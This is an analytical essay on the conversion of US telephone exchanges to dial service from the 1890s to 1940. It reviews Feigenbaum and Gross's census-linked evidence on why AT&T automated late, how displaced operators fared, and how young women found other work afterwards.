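In their model of why large cities automated first, the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible pairs of subscribers, so serving twice as many subscribers costs about four times as much. Staffing needs would not literally rise that steeply, since most subscribers never call most of the others, and their data show no such rise. In 1910, operators made up an average of 0.21% of adults both in the cities that switched to dial in 1921–1925, which had 117,000 adults on average, and in the places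 still without dial in 1940, which had about 4,000. Small exchanges needed someone at the board even when few people called, which raises their figure, but if costs had grown with the square of the network, the large cities would still have had a much higher share of operators. Nationally, the industry's employment fell from 15.5 people per million calls in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T had installed any dial telephones.

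Growth did make individual calls harder to connect. More of them crossed between exchanges and needed two or three operators, who had to learn more exchange names and find more positions on the board. Automatic equipment also became more complicated as exchanges grew, but only gradually. The Bureau of Standards gives the number of machines needed if ten in every hundred lines are making calls at once:

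| Lines | Selectors | Connectors | Machines per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 40 |

A hundredfold increase in lines therefore only doubles the number of machines per line. (The count leaves out the simpler switch that each line also needs.)

AT&T also worried about finding enough operators. According to a 1930 company memo, telephone service would "in a few years" need most of the young women in American cities if growth continued. The company had made the shortage worse by hiring from such a narrow group, though Feigenbaum and Gross think hiring more widely would only have postponed the problem.

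### Why AT&T waited

The first commercial automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in November 1892. Strowger had offered his system to the Bell companies, AT&T's local subsidiaries, but they did not reply, according to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019), a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond history. His customers were independent companies, thousands of which entered the business after Bell's original patents expired in 1894. Many served small towns and rural areas, where it was hard to provide operators around the clock. By 1910, about 300,000 subscribers had automatic service, roughly 4% of the total, an estimate based on the industry censuses of 1907 and 1912.

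Large firms usually adopt expensive machinery before small ones do. Price explains why telephone companies did the opposite partly by costs, since automatic switching, too, became more expensive per customer as a network grew. The Bureau of Standards' figures support this, but the increase looks too gradual to explain AT&T's 25-year delay. The quality of the alternative probably mattered more. Without a machine, a village exchange might have no service at night, while AT&T's city exchanges already had fast and accurate operators.

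The Bell companies also thought of the telephone as a personal service. Operators knew their regular customers by name, took messages, made wake-up calls and summoned the doctor. With a dial, customers had to do part of the work themselves.

AT&T began experimenting with automatic equipment in 1902, and in 1904 its engineers studied independent exchanges in Chicago, Dayton and several other cities. According to an internal history that Feigenbaum and Gross quote, the early trials did not bring "material savings or better service than manual". AT&T tested the equipment almost continuously from 1907, but the machines took another decade to match operators' speed and accuracy.

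In 1917, AT&T's engineering department recommended automatic switching for local calls in large cities with several exchanges and keeping operators in smaller ones. It expected the machines to cut the number of operators needed by 70–80%. The first AT&T dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Price dates Bell's first "fully automated" office to December 1921, apparently using a stricter definition.

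### What had to change along with the switch

Even a good automatic switch was of little use to AT&T by itself. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that connecting calls was tied to almost everything else the company did, so replacing operators meant redesigning much of the business.

Every subscriber needed a new telephone and had to learn to use it. Companies used newspapers, radio, film previews and in-person demonstrations to teach people to dial, and some customers resented having to dial. Operators had also timed calls and written the tickets used for billing, so companies needed other ways to do both. Exchanges needed new wiring and sometimes new buildings. Because a large city switched over gradually, its automatic exchanges had to pass calls to and from manual ones, which required special switchboards. Costs shifted from wages to equipment, and companies needed regulators' approval to change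 their prices.

Telephone numbers were a less obvious problem. In a city with several exchanges, a caller asked the operator for an exchange by name and a four-digit number. A dial with ten numbered holes could not transmit a name. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the numbers, so callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service in large cities might have been impossible without this change.

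They use a simple model to show how such connections can hold up automation. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that a call costs 85 cents when people do both the switching and the billing. A machine that does only the switching saves 10 cents, but its mismatch with the old way of billing adds 15 cents, so the call now costs 90 cents. Automating the billing as well saves another 10 cents and removes the 15-cent penalty, so the cost falls to 65 cents. The company would lose money on the first change alone even if the machine were free, but it gains from making both changes if the savings cover the price of all the new equipment. A company in this position may do nothing for years and then change everything together.

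The model assumes that mismatched methods are costly, but nobody has measured how much they cost AT&T. The company's failed trials suggest a simpler reason for the delay before 1917, namely that the machines were not yet good enough. The two explanations are hard to separate because much of the engineering went into making automatic switches work with the existing network.

There is better evidence that automation also changed other jobs at telephone companies. Feigenbaum and Gross used difference-in-differences to estimate how cutovers changed telephone employment in cities of up to 100,000 people. The number of female operators fell by about 36%. (They call it nearly 50%, but their estimate is in logarithms and has to be converted.) The number of female clerks in the industry rose by about 10%, managers by 9% and electrical engineers by 14%, while the number of electricians fell by 10%.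 Most of these occupations were small, so the increases amounted to few jobs. These changes show that companies reorganized when they automated, which is consistent with the theory, but not that the need to reorganize caused the delay.

Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that being a regulated monopoly slowed AT&T, partly because regulators set prices in a way that rewarded investment in equipment. Automation also took decades in Britain (1912 to 1976) and Australia (1912 to 1991). But government postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether competition would have sped up automation. In the United States, AT&T's competitors automated first.

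### Slow across the country, sudden in each town

Dial service reached 32% of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The Depression slowed new installations, and wartime limits on copper almost stopped them, but these interruptions were too short to explain why the conversion took almost sixty years after Norfolk switched. The last exchange to switch to dial, in June 1978, served Santa Catalina, a California island with about 2,000 residents.

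The last places to get dial service were mainly small. Among the cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied, 98% of the largest 50 had at least some dial service by 1940, compared with 79% of those ranked 51 to 100, 31% of the next 400, and 7% of the rest. In a small town, dial equipment replaced only a few operators, so it wasn't worth buying until it became cheaper or the town grew. More than two-fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940, so there were a great many small exchanges.

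For the operators in any one town, the change was much more abrupt. Before the switch, the company usually spent two to three years seeking regulatory approval, installing the equipment, delivering dial telephones and printing new directories. It still needed operators during this time, and it brought in temporary staff to fill jobs it would soon eliminate.

The cutover to dial usually came at midnight on a Saturday, when few people were calling. In just a few minutes, technicians cut the wires to the manual switchboard and connected the lines to the new machines. In towns and small cities, every subscriber typically changed to dial that night. Large cities converted one exchange at a time, sometimes over decades.

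### The work that was left

The new machines handled only local calls. Companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and for subscribers who did not yet have dial service. *Telephone Operators*, on the engineering history site ETHW, says that long-distance and collect calls, which the recipient pays for, were the last to need operators.

These calls took more judgment than local ones. For a long-distance call, one operator wrote the details on a ticket. Another found a free line toward the distant city, often with the help of operators along the route, and timed the conversation for billing. If the lines were full, she called the customer back later. Information operators looked up numbers by name and address in lists that included changes too recent for the printed directory.

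Feigenbaum and Gross argue that this is why the remaining jobs went to better-trained, more experienced women. After a cutover, the average age of a city's operators rose by about 1.6 years, and the share aged 26 or over rose by 6 percentage points. This fits their explanation, but the average age would also have risen if companies had simply stopped hiring beginners.

The technicians who maintained the automatic equipment were mostly men. Telephone companies already divided their staff this way, with operators in the traffic department and repair crews in the plant department. AT&T's 1917 job classification named one group "central office installation and maintenance men". Women made up only about 1% of the industry's linemen and electrical engineers. The new technical jobs were in trades that already excluded nearly all women, and experience as an operator did not qualify a woman for them.

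### Wages, unions and city size

Price thinks rising wages during and after the First World War were probably the main reason the Bell companies changed their minds. Higher wages and a shortage of operators appear in AT&T's records, alongside the difficulty of running large manual networks. In 1921 the Bureau of Standards observed that recent economic conditions had greatly stimulated automatic switching, but it did not say which conditions. However, AT&T had been testing the equipment for years before the war, and its engineers recommended it in 1917, before the postwar rise in wages that Price emphasizes.

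Feigenbaum and Gross tested whether cities with tighter labor markets automated sooner. They found no link between cutovers and the share of young women who had jobs in 1910, and no unusual rise in young women's employment in the years before a cutover. But the share of employed young women who worked as operators did rise in those years, which suggests that AT&T's own growth was straining the supply of operators. These tests are limited because employment rates are only a rough guide to wages. More importantly, higher wages nationwide may have helped persuade AT&T to start automating without determining which cities it automated first.

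City size predicted that order best, with nearly ten times the explanatory power of the other traits tested, which included income, schooling, unions and strikes. Unions may still have mattered in the few cities that had them. Cities where operators had unionized by 1920 were 8.6 percentage points more likely to have a cutover by 1940, about the same difference as having nearly twice the population. Managers may have wanted to escape organized labor, or unions may have formed in places that were likely to automate anyway. A history of strikes made no statistically clear difference. Company-controlled unions replaced the independent ones in the early 1920s, so any threat from organized operators had probably weakened before most cutovers.

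Even population accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in which cities had dial service by 1940. Managers at about two dozen regional companies decided when to convert each city, and they sometimes treated similar cities very differently. Worcester, Massachusetts, an industrial city somewhat larger than Lawrence and Lowell, switched to dial in June 1930, more than five years after Lawrence and almost nine years before Lowell. An operator's chance of losing her switchboard in a given year therefore depended partly on decisions that had little to do with her or her city.

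## What happened to operators whose exchanges were automated

A 1933 Women's Bureau report by Ethel Best drew on a survey of 78 operators in two cities who had lost their jobs to dial service. A year after the job losses, 18 of them worked for the telephone company again, some at exchanges in other cities. Another 33 had found work elsewhere: ten in shops, eight in clerical jobs, seven at other employers' private switchboards, four in factories, and four in jobs such as waitressing, nursing or beauty work. Feigenbaum and Gross, who summarize the survey, add that many of the women had spent time unemployed and then earned less than before.

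The other 27 women, about a third, apparently had no paid work. It is hard to tell how many would have been working if their exchanges had kept the switchboards. At AT&T's highest turnover rate of 40% a year, about 31 of any 78 operators would have left within a year anyway, many of them to marry. The Depression may also have made it harder for these women to find work. Separating the effect of the dial from these other causes requires a comparison with similar women whose jobs survived, and it helps to know how telephone companies cut their staff.

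### How companies cut their staff

In *The Dial Telephone and Unemployment*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) estimated that full conversion to dial eliminated about two-thirds of operators' jobs. The Bureau compared an exchange's staff after the change with the number it would have needed to handle its growing traffic by hand, so the estimate includes jobs that nobody had yet held. The actual reduction matters more for the women already at the switchboard. In the nine exchanges and companies that fit the two-thirds pattern, the number of operators fell by 55%, from 1,749 to 792, over periods of at least three years.

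Exchanges that connected many long-distance calls kept more of their operators when they automated. In three cases where another company handled most or all of the long-distance calls, the number of operators fell from 524 to 51. Even the smallest rural exchange lost three operators when it automated, one for each eight-hour shift.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also published yearly figures for one of the nine exchanges, which had about 20,000 telephones and switched almost entirely to dial between the 1926 and 1927 counts:

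| Year | All operators | Experienced | Trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 288 | 214 | 74 |
| 1926 | 279 | 244 | 35 |
| 1927 | 187 | 186 | 1 |
| 1928 | 157 | 157 | 0 |
| 1929 | 129 | 123 | 6 |
| 1930 | 124 | 120 | 4 |

The exchange had halved its intake of trainees before the dial arrived, and afterwards it took on almost none. The number of operators fell by a third between 1926 and 1927. At the highest turnover rates, resignations alone could explain that drop. But the yearly totals don't show who left or why, and experienced operators probably resigned less often than beginners. The exchange offered women few other jobs. It employed 147 fewer women and 11 more men in 1930 than in 1925.

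A telephone company could reduce or avoid layoffs through attrition, which means shrinking a workforce by not replacing people who leave. Because an exchange needed a full staff until the cutover to automatic switching, the company could fill vacancies with temporary workers until then. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that an exchange has 100 permanent operators, will need 45 after the cutover, and uses temporary workers to replace everyone who leaves in the two years before it. If 40% of the permanent operators resign each year, 36 will remain at the cutover, and the company can keep them all. If only 20% resign each year, 64 will remain and 19 will lose their jobs.

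A cutover to dial was harder on permanent operators when few of them wanted to leave. During the 1920s, displaced operators could also hope for a place at another exchange. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Bell companies employed 118,000 operators in 1921 and 162,000 in 1929, even though dial telephones had grown to a quarter of all their telephones. In 1930 the number of operators fell by almost 18,000.

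One company that automated after the 1929 crash had more surplus operators than resignations and openings at other exchanges could absorb. It kept many of them on, mostly part time, which presumably meant less pay. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted, the company still had 310 of its original 591 operators, about 90 more than expected under the usual one-third rule, partly because the change was so recent.

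Telephone companies also "sought the cooperation" of local businesses "in finding possible work for the operators affected", according to Best, whom Feigenbaum and Gross quote. This suggests that the companies did not expect every operator to resign or be transferred. The operators had some warning, since local newspapers nearly always reported cutovers so that people would know when to start dialing.

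Operators had little organized power to demand more because their independent unions had disappeared before most exchanges were automated. *Labor Unions and Telephone Operators*, a history of the union movement, traces its origins to Boston and to operators' anger at managers who made them handle as many calls as possible and speak only in memorized phrases.

The British Post Office, which ran the country's telephones, had formal rules for surplus operators. The Postmaster-General, Sir Kingsley Wood, explained them in Parliament in December 1933 (Hansard, 1933). The Post Office first looked for operators who had already applied to move to another office. If there were not enough, it could transfer others against their will, and those under 21 then got a pay rise. Volunteers got none, which one member of Parliament thought unfair. The rules applied to any surplus of staff, whether or not an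 automatic exchange had caused it.

### Following operators for ten years

Feigenbaum and Gross followed far more women than Best did, and for much longer. They used family trees on FamilySearch, a genealogy website, to find 16,253 operators from the 1920 census in the 1930 census, and 11,220 from the 1930 census in the 1940 census. They limited the study to cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, where the cutover usually covered the whole city.

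Feigenbaum and Gross compared each operator with working women who lived in the same census district, an area of roughly 1,000 people. These neighbors were within five years of her age and matched her in race, marital status, whether they had children, and whether they and their parents were born in the United States. About three-quarters of the operators had at least one such neighbor whom the researchers could also follow, and the average was 4.7.

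The study then uses difference-in-differences to compare the operators with their neighbors. In cities without a cutover, women who had been operators were 24 percentage points more likely than their neighbors to be telephone-company operators ten years later, compared with 16 points in cities with a cutover. The estimated effect of the cutover is therefore a reduction of 8 points.

Comparing operators with their neighbors removes the effect of anything that affected all working women in a city, such as the closing of a large store. Comparing that gap across cities then removes the effect of anything that affected operators everywhere, which matters because switchboard work was also becoming more efficient without the dial. For example, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, operators could handle about 10% more ordinary local calls at the busiest times when they stopped repeating every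 number back to the caller. Changes like this reduced the number of operators companies needed even in cities that kept their switchboards.

The table shows how much a cutover changed the chance of each outcome ten years later, in percentage points. Ages are from the first census. The figures come from the strictest version of the analysis, which compares each operator only with her own neighbors. Estimates in parentheses are not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

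| Ten years later | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 | Aged 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone-company operator | −5.0 | −8.3 | −12.0 |
| Other job in the telephone industry | +1.4 | (+0.4) | (+2.3) |
| Operator in another industry | (+0.5) | (+1.2) | (+0.5) |
| Working at all | (−2.8) | (−3.2) | −7.5 |
| Married, if single at first | (+0.7) | (−2.0) | (+6.3) |
| In a lower-paying occupation, if working | (+6.2) | +18.6 | (+6.1) |

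### Why older operators lost more

Older operators lost the most switchboard jobs mainly because more of them would have kept those jobs without automation. In cities without a cutover to dial, operators over 25 were about 40 percentage points more likely than their neighbors to be operators a decade later. For those aged 16 to 20, the gap was 17 points. Switching to dial reduced the gap by about 30% in both groups, and by about a third among women aged 21 to 25.

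Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that automation did the most harm to workers who had the least time to adjust and had invested the most in the occupation. The percentages suggest a simpler explanation for the loss of switchboard jobs. The switch to dial seems to have been about equally risky at any age for women who would otherwise have stayed for ten years, but there were many more such women among the older operators. Most of the younger operators would have left even if their exchange had not switched.

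Automation apparently reduced the number of existing operators who were still operators ten years later by only about a third. That is a surprisingly small drop, given that typical exchanges cut their operators by more than half. Companies probably protected experienced women by hiring fewer beginners, as the exchange with 20,000 telephones did. Some women also moved to switchboards in other cities, where the census still counted them as operators. So although the cutover removed most of a city's local switching work overnight, much of the job loss fell on girls who had not yet been hired.

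The consequences were more serious for older operators who lost their jobs. After a cutover, those over 25 were 7.5 percentage points less likely to be working at all, which means that about one in eight of those who would otherwise have had a job did not. Operators of this age were 5 points more likely than their neighbors to be working ten years later if there was no cutover, but 2.5 points less likely if there was one.

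The evidence that younger women escaped this harm is weaker. In the strictest comparison, their employment fell by about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A looser comparison, between operators and matched women across the whole city, shows a clear fall of 4.1 points for those aged 16 to 20. The difference between the age groups is also too uncertain to establish that employment effects rose with age, partly because women over 25 provide only 13% of the observations.

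In the 2022 version of their study, Feigenbaum and Gross note that research on other declining occupations broadly finds larger losses among younger or less skilled workers. Operators may have been different because most young women expected to give up paid work within a few years. For the minority who wanted to keep working, operating a switchboard was one of the few jobs that could become a career, so losing it hurt them. Feigenbaum and Gross contrast this finding with the economist James Bessen's more optimistic account of automation (2015), and their evidence supports the contrast.

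### Where displaced operators went

According to ETHW, many displaced operators went to work at switchboards in office buildings, while others left work to become wives or mothers. The first claim is plausible, because the census count of operators outside the telephone industry rose from fewer than 6,000 in 1920 to 41,000 in 1940. But the linked records show that a cutover raised an operator's chance of holding one of these jobs ten years later by about 1 percentage point at most, so other people must have filled nearly all of them.

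In Best's survey, 7 of 78 women (9%) were working at private switchboards after a year. The survey and census findings are compatible if some women took these jobs at first but left before the census. Best's two cities may also have had more private switchboards than most. And some of the seven women might have moved to a private switchboard even if their exchange had not switched to dial, since operators in cities without a cutover were also more likely than their neighbors to end up at one.

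Few operators moved into other jobs at telephone companies. Such moves account for about 1 point of the 8-point fall in the chance of being a telephone-company operator. This is consistent with a Bureau of Labor Statistics calculation that, at 1921 levels of output per worker, the Bell companies would have needed 69,421 more operators in 1930 than they had, and 71,844 more employees overall. If the new equipment had created many jobs for technicians or clerks, the second figure should have been noticeably smaller than the first. The calculation is crude because it counts a local call and a long-distance call as the same amount of work, but any gain in other jobs was clearly small compared with the reduction in operators needed.

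Newspaper stories about cutovers sometimes mentioned that operators were leaving to marry. Feigenbaum and Gross find little evidence that the change to dial service led more operators to marry. Of the single women aged 16 to 20 in their sample, 79% had married ten years later, and cutovers had no clear effect on that share. Single operators over 25 may have been more likely to marry after losing their jobs, but the estimated increase ranges from 3 to 6 percentage points depending on the comparison, and chance could explain either figure. Cutovers also had no clear effect on whether women had children.

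The evidence that displaced operators moved away is somewhat better. Feigenbaum and Gross checked whether the women were living more than 10, 25 or 50 miles from where they had started, and whether they had changed city, local labor market or state. Every measure shows more migration after a cutover, mainly among women who had been over 20 in the first census. The effects are small, and some are imprecise. The census does not record why people moved, but some of these women probably transferred to other exchanges, as some in Best's survey did, and others may have left because there was no suitable work locally.

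### What happened to their pay

Among women still working after ten years, exposed operators were about 11 percentage points less likely to be in the same occupation and industry. Feigenbaum and Gross describe them as nearly 40% more likely to switch careers, but that figure appears to come from dividing 11 points by the 28% of women in the sample who had stayed in the same line of work. Relative to the 72% who had switched, the increase is about 15%.

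The study has no data on individual women's earnings, so Feigenbaum and Gross scored each occupation by the median earnings of women who held it in 1940. Exposed operators who were still working had scores about 5.4% (0.056 log points) lower than they would have had without a cutover.

At the end of the decade, operators exposed to a cutover were still in slightly better-paid occupations than their neighbors, but by a smaller margin than other operators. Unexposed operators' scores were 8% higher than their neighbors' scores, while exposed operators' scores were a little over 2% higher. Feigenbaum and Gross describe this result in a way that is easy to misread, writing that exposed operators' scores fell 5% while unexposed operators' scores rose 8%. Their table compares women's scores at the end of the decade and does not measure how each woman's score changed, so it does not show that exposed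 operators' own scores fell.

Feigenbaum and Gross write that roughly 10% of the operators exposed to automation ended up in a lower-paying job, but their table shows that automation raised the chance of this by about 10 percentage points. Across the whole sample of operators and neighbors, 22% of those still working had moved to lower-paying jobs. The share among exposed operators was therefore probably closer to 30% than to 10%.

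In the strictest comparison, the increase was largest for operators who had been 21 to 25, at 18.6 points. Older women did not necessarily find better jobs. Some may have had to choose between a poorly paid job and none, and these figures leave out those who stopped working. The difference between the age groups is also much smaller in the looser comparison, 12.5 points against 9.0, so the 18.6-point figure may be partly due to chance.

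Occupation scores could understate or overstate what operators lost. They don't reflect the loss from starting again at the bottom, because a senior operator who became a beginning typist gets the same score as a typist with ten years' experience. Best's finding that many women earned less after being displaced suggests that such losses were common.

On the other hand, the scores may make switchboard work look better paid than it had been for most of these women. Young white women born in the United States made up 68.5% of telephone-industry operators in 1920 but only 27.8% in 1940, when operators were much older and more experienced. If pay rose with experience, the median operator earned more relative to other women in 1940 than in 1920, and an operator who left for an average clerical job would appear to have lost more than she did. The 5.4% figure is good evidence that displaced operators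 moved to lower-paid kinds of work, but it is a poor measure of how much income they lost.

### Who is missing from the family trees

Feigenbaum and Gross began with 96,183 operators in the 1920 census and 61,110 in the 1930 census. About 35% of the 1920 group and 37% of the 1930 group had a page on FamilySearch, and about half of those pages linked to the next census. The study therefore follows 17% of the 1920 group and 18% of the 1930 group.

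People usually add their own ancestors to FamilySearch, so a woman with grandchildren is more likely to appear there than a woman who had no children. Members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which has ties to the site, are probably overrepresented too. To correct for such differences, Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to women who resembled those missing from the linked sample. They accounted for age, race, marital status, children, state of birth and residence, and how common a woman's name was.

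These weights can only use what the first census recorded, and the 1920 census could not show whether a single 20-year-old operator would later marry or have children. Women who stayed single were the most likely to spend their working lives as operators, and few left descendants to research their histories. The sample therefore probably has too few of the women with the most to lose, which would make the average harm look smaller than it was.

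Two checks in the study make it unlikely that the linking itself created the differences between cities. Operators in cities with cutovers were as likely as operators elsewhere to appear in the linked sample, and the results are similar for women who were single in both censuses or married in both. The checks do not fix the shortage of lifelong single women, because both leave out women who are not in the family trees.

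The ten-year gap between censuses also hides how long women were out of work. A woman who lost her job in 1921, was out of work for two years and then found an equally good one would look unharmed in 1930. Another who lost her job a month before the 1930 census might look permanently unemployed when she was about to start work somewhere else. The linked records are most useful for showing lasting changes, while Best's small survey shows some of the difficulty in the first year.

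The main estimates also combine two very different decades. An operator whose exchange switched to dial in 1925 was looking for work while the Bell companies were still adding operators, but one whose exchange switched in 1931 had to compete with millions of unemployed people. Comparing operators with their neighbors removes the general effect of the Depression on working women, but not the extra harm of having to find a new job when there were so few. The averages may therefore overstate the harm to operators displaced in the 1920s and understate the harm to those displaced during the Depression.

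## How young women found other work after the dial

Girls who were still in school when their city switched to dial could no longer count on the telephone company for a first job. Feigenbaum and Gross compared successive generations of young women in the same cities and found that after the switch, the share with jobs changed about as much as it did in similar cities that kept their operators. Other local employers seem to have hired the women who would have become operators, a process called absorption, but why they did so is much less certain.

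### Comparing generations in the same cities

The comparison covers 2,845 cities that had between 2,000 and 100,000 people in 1920. Of these, 261 had a cutover by 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross used the complete censuses of 1910, 1920, 1930 and 1940 to count how many women of each age from 16 to 25 had jobs in each city, and in which occupations. They included only white women born in the United States, who made up about 90% of telephone-company operators.

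Like the study of incumbents, this one uses difference-in-differences, but it compares women of the same age in different censuses rather than following individuals from one census to the next. Comparing a city's 20-year-olds in 1930, who were children in 1920, with its 20-year-olds in 1920 shows how prospects changed for women of that age.

High schools grew faster in larger cities. To avoid mistaking this growth for an effect of the dial, Feigenbaum and Gross let the trend at each age vary with city size.

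The earlier tests found no unusual rise in young women's employment before cutovers, which suggests that strong job growth in the cities that switched was not hiding the harm. The results also barely changed when the analysis allowed for how fast each city's industries were likely to grow, based on national trends. The number of young women in these cities kept growing after the cutover, so women without work leaving town does not explain why employment rates did not fall.

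After a cutover to dial, the number of young operators dropped by 50% to 80%. The drop appeared within two years and did not reverse. The cutover eliminated nearly 2% of young women's jobs, and a larger share of the youngest women's jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that, because turnover was high, the dial may have eliminated a potential first job for 10% to 15% of women in the generations that had supplied the most operators.

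### How certain the employment result is

The table shows the estimated change after a cutover, in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses. Percentages are of all young women in the group, whether or not they worked.

| Share of young women who were | Aged 16–25 | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone-company operators | −0.66 (0.05) | −0.75 (0.08) | −0.57 (0.05) |
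| Working at all | +0.03 (0.43) | −0.01 (0.57) | +0.08 (0.46) |
| In school | +0.12 (0.25) | +0.25 (0.46) | −0.01 (0.13) |
| Married | +0.08 (0.30) | −0.04 (0.25) | +0.20 (0.38) |

The estimated effects of the switch to dial on young women's employment are very close to zero, and young women do not seem to have stayed in school or married instead. But the standard errors for employment are large compared with the number of jobs that disappeared. Only about 1.2% of young women in these cities were operators at any one time, so even if none of those who lost the chance to be operators had found other work, young women's employment rate would have fallen by less than a percentage point.

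In a group of 10,000 young women, about 4,000 would have jobs, and the cutover would eliminate 66 operators' jobs. The best estimate is that three more women would be working afterwards than without the cutover, but the 95% margin of error runs from 81 fewer to 87 more. That range includes a loss of all 66 jobs, with none of the would-be operators finding other work. Such a loss also falls just inside the 90% range, which is why Feigenbaum and Gross write that they can rule it out only at just above the 10% significance level. They cannot rule out that half of the would-be operators went without work, and the test is even weaker for teenagers alone.

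Analyses of other groups of cities give some reassurance. In the 2022 version of the study, Feigenbaum and Gross examined 517 cities whose local newspapers were available for every year from 1917 to 1940, which makes it less likely that they missed a cutover. Employment in those cities fell by 0.29 points (standard error 0.58). They also compared about 160 larger cities by how much of their telephone service was dial by 1940. Complete conversion was associated with a rise in employment of 0.43 points, but the standard error was 1.17. School attendance grew about 1.5 points less in the larger cities that converted more fully, so those cities probably differed in ways that had little to do with telephones.

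None of these estimates is clearly different from zero, and some are positive while others are negative. Other work most likely absorbed all or nearly all of the young women affected. The study's summary, that automation "did not reduce" later generations' employment, is more definite than its estimates justify.

### Which jobs grew

Feigenbaum and Gross also estimated how the mix of young women's jobs changed. They chose six alternatives to switchboard work, using census counts of common jobs, pay surveys, and the Women's Bureau's account of where displaced operators had gone. The estimates are shares of working young women, so the fall in operators is larger than in the previous table. Estimates in parentheses are not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

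| Change in share of working women, in points | Aged 16–25 | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone-company operators | −1.51 | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 | (+0.49) | +0.55 |
| Office machine operators | (+0.05) | (+0.03) | (+0.06) |
| Other office clerks | (−0.26) | (−0.21) | (−0.31) |
| Sales clerks | (+0.08) | (+0.18) | (−0.02) |
| Beauty parlor workers | +0.12 | (+0.12) | (+0.11) |
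| Restaurant workers | +0.81 | +1.20 | +0.44 |

The share of working women aged 16 to 25 employed in typing and secretarial work, restaurants and beauty parlors rose by a combined 1.45 percentage points, almost exactly as much as the share working at switchboards fell. Because the shares of all occupations must add up to 100%, a fall in one means an equal combined rise in the others, even if every would-be operator stayed at home. The evidence that young women found other work therefore comes from the employment rate, while this table helps show where they found it.

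The gains were very uneven. If the lost 1.51 points had spread across other occupations in proportion to their size, typing and secretarial work would have gained about 0.18 points and restaurant work about 0.06. Typing and secretarial work gained almost three times its proportional share, and restaurant work about thirteen times. Factory work, teaching, nursing and work in private households, all common jobs for women, did not grow significantly.

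Office work as a whole also gained less than typing did. If the estimated fall in other clerks is real, the gain was only about 0.3 points, a fifth of what switchboards lost. Restaurants gained more than half as much as switchboards lost.

The kind of work young women found varied considerably with age. Among teenagers, the growth in restaurant work equaled almost two-thirds of the fall in operators, and the growth in typing about a quarter. Among women aged 21 to 25, the growth in typing equaled nearly half of the fall, and the growth in restaurant work less than two-fifths. In a 1926 pay survey, typists and stenographers earned about as much as operators, while restaurant workers earned less. In *Adjusting to Automation*, a 2020 post on the Broadstreet blog, Feigenbaum says women in their twenties found jobs at similar pay, while those aged 16 to 18 tended to end up in worse-paid service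 work.

Schooling may explain this. A girl who left school at sixteen had probably not learned shorthand, but restaurants hired people without qualifications, as telephone companies had done when they trained their own beginners. If schooling was the reason, teenagers lost an employer that would have taught them a fairly well-paid job. The census of these years cannot confirm this because it did not record what courses girls had taken.

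After a cutover, occupation scores fell by about 1.9% among working teenagers and by 0.2% among working women aged 21 to 25, though the smaller decline could easily be chance. The decline for the whole group was 1.0%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. That average includes everyone who worked, most of whom would never have been operators. If the entire decline fell on the 1.51% who would have been operators, each of them lost the equivalent of about two-thirds of the average young woman's score. That seems too much for a group in which many became typists. Either the true decline was nearer the bottom of the margin of error, or some other young women also moved into worse-paid jobs.

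The evidence that restaurant work grew is also stronger than the evidence that typing did. In the 517 cities with continuous newspapers, the gain in restaurant work, 0.61 points, was statistically significant, while the gain in typing, 0.45 points, could be due to chance. The same is true in the larger cities. Feigenbaum and Gross also noted in 2022 that secretarial work may already have been growing faster in cities about to switch to dial than in other cities. If so, some of the increase would have happened anyway.

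### Whether wages fell or other workers lost out

The simplest explanation for how young women found other work is that they accepted lower pay. When the telephone company stopped hiring, more of them would have applied to offices and restaurants, so employers could have hired more of them at lower wages. Employment would have recovered, but every typist and waitress in town would have earned less, including those who had never wanted to work at a switchboard.

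The 1940 census was the first to ask about wages, so nobody can compare pay before and after the switch to dial in most of these cities. Feigenbaum and Gross instead calculated weekly pay in 1939 and compared young women in cities that switched shortly before that year with those in cities that switched shortly after. They also checked whether young women earned less relative to older women, or to men, in cities with dial service. They found no consistent sign of lower pay, either for young women overall or in the jobs that had grown.

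However, the margins of error are wide enough to allow wage changes of 10% in either direction, and a much smaller cut could have led employers to add enough jobs to replace those lost. The cutover eliminated about 1.5% of young women's jobs. If employers hire 1% more young women for every 1% that wages fall (a made-up figure), a wage cut of roughly 1.5% would create as many jobs elsewhere. If employers were only a third as responsive, the cut would have to be 4.5%. The data could not detect a cut of either size. The wage evidence therefore rules out a collapse in young women's pay, but it does little to rule out the possibility that slightly lower wages led other employers to hire more of them.

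Feigenbaum and Gross estimated how the share of jobs held by young, white, American-born women changed in each growing occupation after a cutover, and found that it did not rise. It should have risen if would-be operators had been taking jobs from other people. The total number of typists, stenographers and secretaries also rose by about 6% relative to other cities, according to the 2022 version, so the young women in those jobs were probably not just replacing someone else.

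The evidence on restaurants is less reassuring. The total number of restaurant workers rose by an estimated 2%, with a standard error of 3%, which is too imprecise to show whether the industry grew. The share of employed nonwhite women, most of them Black, who worked in restaurants fell by 0.33 percentage points, a third of the average share of 1%. Feigenbaum and Gross call this modest evidence that white women's gains came at Black women's expense. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and it is one of about a dozen such estimates for different groups, so it could easily have arisen by chance. It still deserves a closer look, because it would mean that automation took restaurant work from Black women, who had been shut out of the switchboard jobs.

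### Why the dial itself did not create the jobs

Automation can create work directly when people are needed to look after the machines or do the tasks they leave undone. After a cutover, young women were no more likely to hold other jobs at telephone companies or to work at private switchboards in hotels, hospitals and offices. Telephone companies did hire extra clerks, but far too few to make a difference to the city's young women as a whole.

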